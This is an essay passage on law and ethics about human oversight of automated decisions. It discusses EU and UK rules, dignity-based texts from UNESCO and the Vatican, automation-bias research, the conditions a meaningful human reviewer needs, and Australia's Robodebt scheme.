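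### The right to an explanation

The second leading case began when an Austrian phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as too poor. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to submit the disputed information to an authority or court, which decides how much CK may see.

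The words "actually applied" address Tasioulas's worry about fool's gold, because a plausible justification unrelated to the result would not qualify. The Court required an explanation because people cannot contest a decision they don't understand. CK can therefore demand explainability, but not answerability in Tasioulas's sense, since nobody has to tell her that they judged her unable to pay €10 a month.

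The purpose the Court gave for Article 22 also has little to do with dignity. It said the article is meant to protect people against the particular risks of automated processing, and mentioned errors and discrimination.

### Looser rules and later dates

According to Rijo, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22 with a looser rule that took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now generally let machines make significant decisions, but they must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. The stricter rule still applies to decisions based on sensitive data such as religion, political opinions and health, so it would still cover most asylum claims. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in making it.

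The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would turn the right in Article 22 into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and clarify that a machine's decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. The first compromise draft in the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the restructuring, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 and must now negotiate with Parliament, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. For now, Article 22 remains in force unchanged.

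The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that help authorities examine asylum claims and those that help judges interpret facts and law. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against trusting it too readily, and override or stop it. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

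The Act requires that someone can override the system, but it does not generally require anyone to consider each case. An official who supervises 10,000 decisions from a dashboard might satisfy this requirement. The preamble goes further for courts and says the final decision must remain a human activity. Most providers of high-risk systems also certify their own compliance, as Orwat and colleagues noted about the draft, so a company largely decides what counts as adequate oversight.

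Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, it applies even when a person made the final decision with the system's help.

The oversight duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives new dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as asylum and justice, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on the package in May 2026, and Parliament's committees approved it in June by 93 votes to 4, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026). The starting date of the right to an explanation, in Article 86, is less clear because the article is in a different chapter from the oversight duties but covers only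 systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

### Texts that appeal to dignity

Other documents name dignity as their ground but draw very different conclusions from it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 7 requires states to respect human dignity and individual autonomy wherever people develop or use AI. The official commentary warns against reducing people to "mere data points". But the convention does not reserve any decision for a human. States must provide ways to contest decisions and suitable procedural safeguards, and the commentary mentions human review as one example.

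UNESCO's 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which 193 countries adopted, also begins from dignity. It is not binding, but it goes further on who should decide. It allows people to hand over control in limited contexts, but they keep ultimate responsibility. If a decision is irreversible or hard to reverse, or may be a matter of life and death, a human should make the final decision. This would cover the asylum applicant if she is in danger, since nobody can undo what happens to her after she is sent home.

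The recommendation also calls for an "organic, immediate, uncalculated bond of solidarity" among people, which sounds much like Wiggins. But it connects this bond with peaceful societies and care for the natural world, and does not use it to argue that the decider should be human.

*Antiqua et Nova*, which two Vatican departments published in January 2025, bases dignity on the belief that God created human beings in his image. Dignity therefore does not depend on a person's abilities, whereas in some Kantian theories it does. The document holds that only human beings are truly moral agents, able to accept the consequences of their decisions. It concludes that decisions about a patient's treatment "should never be delegated to AI". It also quotes Pope Francis's warning against letting algorithms exclude compassion, mercy, forgiveness and the hope that people can change.

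Pope Leo XIV has continued this teaching. Two days after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that AI posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, he criticised political and military leaders for evading responsibility by delegating decisions about life and death to machines.

The Vatican's position is close to Tasioulas's, since both connect human decisions with taking responsibility. But Tasioulas treats the loss of answerability as a pro tanto reason, one that other reasons can outweigh, whereas the Vatican's rule about patients has no exceptions. Even if a program chose treatments that saved many more lives, a doctor who followed it would have to be able to say the decision was still hers. Whether she could say so honestly would depend on what she did before agreeing.

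### The reviewer who always agrees

From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but did so in about 0.6% of cases, according to research by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group. The clerks had little time and feared trouble with their supervisors, and some thought the program was more objective than they were.

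Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna worked even faster. In 2023 ProPublica reported that they had used a system that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments to reject over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said that the reviews took place after treatment and did not deny anyone care. But a doctor cannot read a patient's name and diagnosis in 1.2 seconds, let alone form a view about them.

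People also defer to machines when they have time to think. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggested rating was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

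De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found more encouraging results in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a study of a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report. A technical fault had produced some wrong scores. The staff did not know about it, but they were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. They had other information about the families, and deciding which reports to investigate was already their job.

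Reviewers who often disagree with a recommendation do not necessarily make better decisions. The economist Alex Albright found that, among defendants with moderate risk scores, Kentucky judges overrode the recommended bail default more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. In the asylum office, an official reviewing the model's 1,000 decisions could easily add more errors than she removes. If she caught half of its 70 errors but wrongly overturned 5% of its 930 correct decisions, the total would rise to about 82 errors. With half the errors caught, she would improve on the model only if she wrongly overturned fewer than 35 correct decisions, which is less than 4% of them.

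In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also thinks that oversight rules can do harm, because they make a flawed system look safe and let its makers blame the person overseeing it. He would instead require an agency to show in advance that using the system is appropriate and that any human oversight will work, and to submit that justification for democratic review.

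This seems right if the purpose of review is to catch errors. But an official who approves everything meets none of the requirements of the arguments from dignity, answerability and recognition, and even one who reduces errors may not meet them.

### What the reviewer would need

The requirements depend on why we want a person there.

| Reason for having a person | What she would need |
|---|---|
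| Answerability (Tasioulas) | Time to study the case, power to overturn the result, and reasons that she can defend to the applicant |
| A proper hearing (Waldron) | A conversation with the applicant before the decision, and power to change the result because of it |
| Recognition (an inference from Wiggins) | A meeting with the applicant, and freedom to act on her own reluctance |
| Role-reversibility (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson) | A position in which others could judge her in the same way |
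| A safeguard against wicked orders | Protection from punishment if she refuses |

Nearly all of these include authority, which has to be real. Officials have only formal power to refuse if the office rates them by how often they agree with the model, or makes them write a two-page report whenever they disagree.

An official with forty files a week can give each of them about an hour. If the office gives her 400 because it expects the model to save money, she has six minutes for each. Studying a file well enough to answer for the result takes almost as long as deciding it without the model, so an office that meets Tasioulas's standard will save little work, though its decisions may become more accurate.

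The requirement that the official have reasons of her own is the hardest to combine with that accuracy. If she always follows her own conclusion, errors return to the 120 per 1,000 that officials used to make. If she always defers to the model, she is a rubber stamp. She could form a view before seeing the model's answer, then review the case again whenever the two differ. Sometimes she would find something that she had missed or that the model had not taken into account. When she found nothing, she would have to tell the applicant that she had believed them but that the model is usually right.

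This answer is sometimes acceptable. A judge who can't analyse DNA herself may rely on a laboratory and still take responsibility for the verdict. But she can explain why the test is evidence about this defendant, and she usually has other evidence to consider. If the official can point only to the model's overall success rate, she has taken responsibility for trusting the model, much as the minister did when he bought it, but she has not judged the applicant's case.

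Contact also conflicts with some of the other requirements. An official who meets the applicant may see that she is frightened, but he may also disbelieve her because she seems too calm. Anyone who wants a human decider for the sake of recognition has to accept that risk, but if the aim is only to give the applicant an explanation, the official could study the file first and meet her afterwards.

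### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight. The tax office had only their income for a longer period, often a whole year, so the scheme spread that income evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what people had reported.

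Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income while he claimed. The scheme divided his A$26,000 by 26 and treated him as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when he had no work. It then sent him a letter, sometimes years later, asking him to explain the difference. If he never saw the letter or couldn't find his payslips, the scheme could bill him for money he did not owe.

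Staff had previously looked into about 20,000 such discrepancies a year, and could ask employers for records. By late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

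A Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023. She called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way would be unlawful without new legislation, but the cabinet approved the scheme without hearing of that advice. The Commission heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts. Its recommendations included a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, explanations in plain language, and a body with the power to audit the systems.

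The worst features of Robodebt came from the policy. Ministers and officials chose to average incomes, to make people disprove their debts, and to count on the savings in the budget. The calculation needed only a division and a subtraction, which a clerk could have done by hand. If the department had hired clerks to do it and sign the letters, the debts would have been just as false and unlawful, but a rule against solely automated decisions might not have applied.

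Automation made the policy cheap enough to apply to hundreds of thousands of people. It also removed the officers who might have phoned an employer or noticed that a man had been out of work. The first letters did not include the compliance helpline's number. Some recipients had been overpaid, and a few may have been billed exactly the right amount. Their position most resembles that of the correctly refused asylum applicant. Their debts were correct, but they too had trouble finding anyone who had looked at their case and could explain it.

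Some people inside the system saw what was wrong. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior managers in 2017 that the department was taking money from people who did not owe it. She had the knowledge and sympathy a reviewer would need, but no power to stop the letters. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, could overturn debts, and in several decisions that year he held that averaging alone could not prove them. The government did not appeal, so no higher court ruled on the question, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The people who had appealed to Carney no longer had to pay, but the department kept using the same method against everyone else for more than two years.
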